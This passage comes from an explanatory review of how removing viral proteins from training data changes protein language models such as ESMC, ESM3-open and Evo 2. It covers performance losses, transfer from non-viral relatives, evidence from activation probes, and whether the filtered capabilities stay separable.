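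Bigot and colleagues found equally uneven learning in ESMC, a newer family of protein models. They measured the share of human viral proteins with a perplexity below 5, meaning the model was roughly as uncertain as if it were choosing among fewer than five equally likely amino acids. That share rose from about 5% to 17% as the models grew from 300 million to 6 billion parameters. It rose by roughly 60 percentage points for retroviruses and papillomaviruses, but most proteins in influenza's family stayed above the threshold.

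They suggest that retroviral proteins are easier to learn because cells have similar proteins. These cellular relatives may help, but the models seem to have learned much of their information about retroviruses from the roughly 12,700 retroviral proteins in the data. If the relatives were enough, a filter that left them in the data should have hurt performance on retroviral proteins relatively little, but performance fell most on those proteins.

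How much a model can learn from non-viral proteins also depends on what it has to predict. At the two largest model sizes, filtering reduced the mutation correlation more in experiments on fitness, which measure how well a mutated protein or virus functions, than in experiments on stability, which measure whether the protein keeps its folded shape. This makes sense because the same chemistry holds viral and non-viral proteins together, while a viral protein's fitness can depend on things specific to viruses, such as how they enter host cells. But the evidence is thin, because only six of the viral experiments in the main benchmark measure stability, and the two kinds of experiment involve different proteins.

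### Removing the non-viral relatives

The widest filter also removed about 1.9 million non-viral proteins that were similar to viral ones. A protein counted as similar if at least 30% of its amino acids matched a viral protein's across at least 80% of their lengths. These similar proteins outnumber the viral proteins more than four to one, so the data contain many connections between viral and non-viral proteins, even though the two appear in separate examples.

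Removing the non-viral relatives made almost no difference in the two smallest models. In the largest, it added 0.086 nats to the viral loss, 1.5 times as much as removing the viral proteins alone. Larger models therefore learn about viral proteins from similar non-viral ones. Some of these relatives may be viral in origin, because viruses can leave genes in their hosts' genomes and a database may list those genes under the host species.

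Transfer between virus families seems limited. In the 650-million-parameter models, narrower filters that removed only some families mostly affected performance on those families. However, other viral proteins and non-viral relatives do seem to help when a family is missing. The narrowest and widest filters both removed the proteins of human-infecting viruses, but loss on these proteins, excluding those of the most dangerous pathogens, was 0.098 nats higher with the widest filter.

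Even the widest filter changed the average loss on non-viral proteins by no more than 0.006 nats. But this average could hide damage to the proteins most closely related to viral ones, which make up about 4% of non-viral proteins in the data. If the test sample has the same share, a 0.1-nat rise in their loss would raise the average by only 0.004 nats. Scoring these relatives separately would be a better test of collateral damage. It would be especially useful with the filter that removes only viral proteins, because the model would still have trained on other relatives.

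### ESM3-open and Evo 2

Developers have already released models trained on data filtered this way. *Simulating 500 million years of evolution with a language model* (Hayes et al., 2025) describes ESM3-open, a protein model with 1.4 billion parameters. The model's developers compiled one list of about 4 million viral proteins that resemble almost nothing but other viral proteins, and another of proteins from organisms on a US government list of dangerous pathogens and toxins. They then removed the 10.6 million training sequences that closely matched either list.

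ESM3-open's average mutation correlation on viral proteins was 0.17, compared with 0.28 for a model trained with the same amount of computing power on unfiltered data. A fixed table of common amino-acid substitutions achieves about 0.17. On non-viral proteins, filtering reduced the correlation only from 0.46 to 0.45. Accuracy at predicting the structures of viral proteins fell less than their mutation correlation, from 0.60 to 0.56 on a scale where 1 is perfect. As with stability, the model seems to have learned much of what it needed for this task from non-viral proteins.

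Evo 2 is a model of DNA, trained on 9.3 trillion nucleotides (the letters of the genetic code). In Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code* (2025), its developers report that they left out pathogens that infect humans and other complex organisms. They kept viruses that infect bacteria. A later update, Arc Institute's *Evo 2*, reports that the exclusions weakened the model's predictions for human viruses, but gives no figure for any loss of accuracy on non-viral DNA. Viral and non-viral material are also less separate in this model's data, because a single example can contain up to a million nucleotides and animal genomes include the remains of ancient retroviruses.

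Results from ESM3-open also show a reason for caution when measuring representational overlap. Bigot and colleagues found that a simple linear classifier could tell viral from cellular proteins using ESM3-open's activations, even though the model's developers had filtered viral proteins out of the training data. In this and other models, the main direction of variation in the activations closely followed how hard a protein was to predict. Well-predicted cellular proteins lay at one end, random sequences at the other, and viral proteins in between.

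Activations for two subjects can therefore be far apart because the model has learned little about one of them, not because it has learned the two separately. This may explain some of the separation in Wybitul and colleagues' experiment, because their models with less overlap had probably also learned less biology.

### Separate examples or dissimilar proteins

The small loss in performance on non-viral proteins is weak evidence that separate examples produce separable capabilities. As with language models, filtering the training data doesn't test whether a capability can be removed from a model that has already learned it. *CoPeP* (2026) used unlearning on protein models for another purpose, applying gradient ascent and training on random labels to proteins that had disappeared from newer versions of a database. The same methods could remove what the public ESM-2 models learned about viral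 proteins, which were in their training data.

The experiments also don't vary co-occurrence, since viral and non-viral proteins appear in separate examples under every filter. Researchers could vary it by training one model on viral proteins joined to the host proteins they bind, and another on the same proteins in separate examples.

Another plausible reason for the small performance loss is that viral and cellular proteins are dissimilar. Viral proteins evolve under different pressures, including high mutation rates and dependence on a host. Bigot and colleagues tested a 600-million-parameter model on 1,723 cellular proteins that entered the database after its training. Its median perplexity was 5.3 on these, compared with 3.2 on older cellular proteins and 15.3 on viral ones. The model had evidently learned patterns that new cellular proteins follow but viral proteins often do not. Groups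 this different might stay separable even if they shared examples.

The proposal's prediction for proteins also depends on which source variables a researcher chooses. "Viral" and "non-viral" don't work as a pair, because every protein is exactly one of them and the second label adds no information. A better pair might be knowledge that applies to all proteins and knowledge that applies only to viral ones. Viral proteins require both, and non-viral proteins require only the first. No protein requires only the second, so the same combination is missing as in the worked example with 1,000 documents.

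On this description, the theory predicts mixed units even though each example is a single protein. The viral proteins correspond to the shared documents, and deleting the virology neuron did harm only on those documents. A test on non-viral proteins would therefore find no damage whether the units were mixed or modular.
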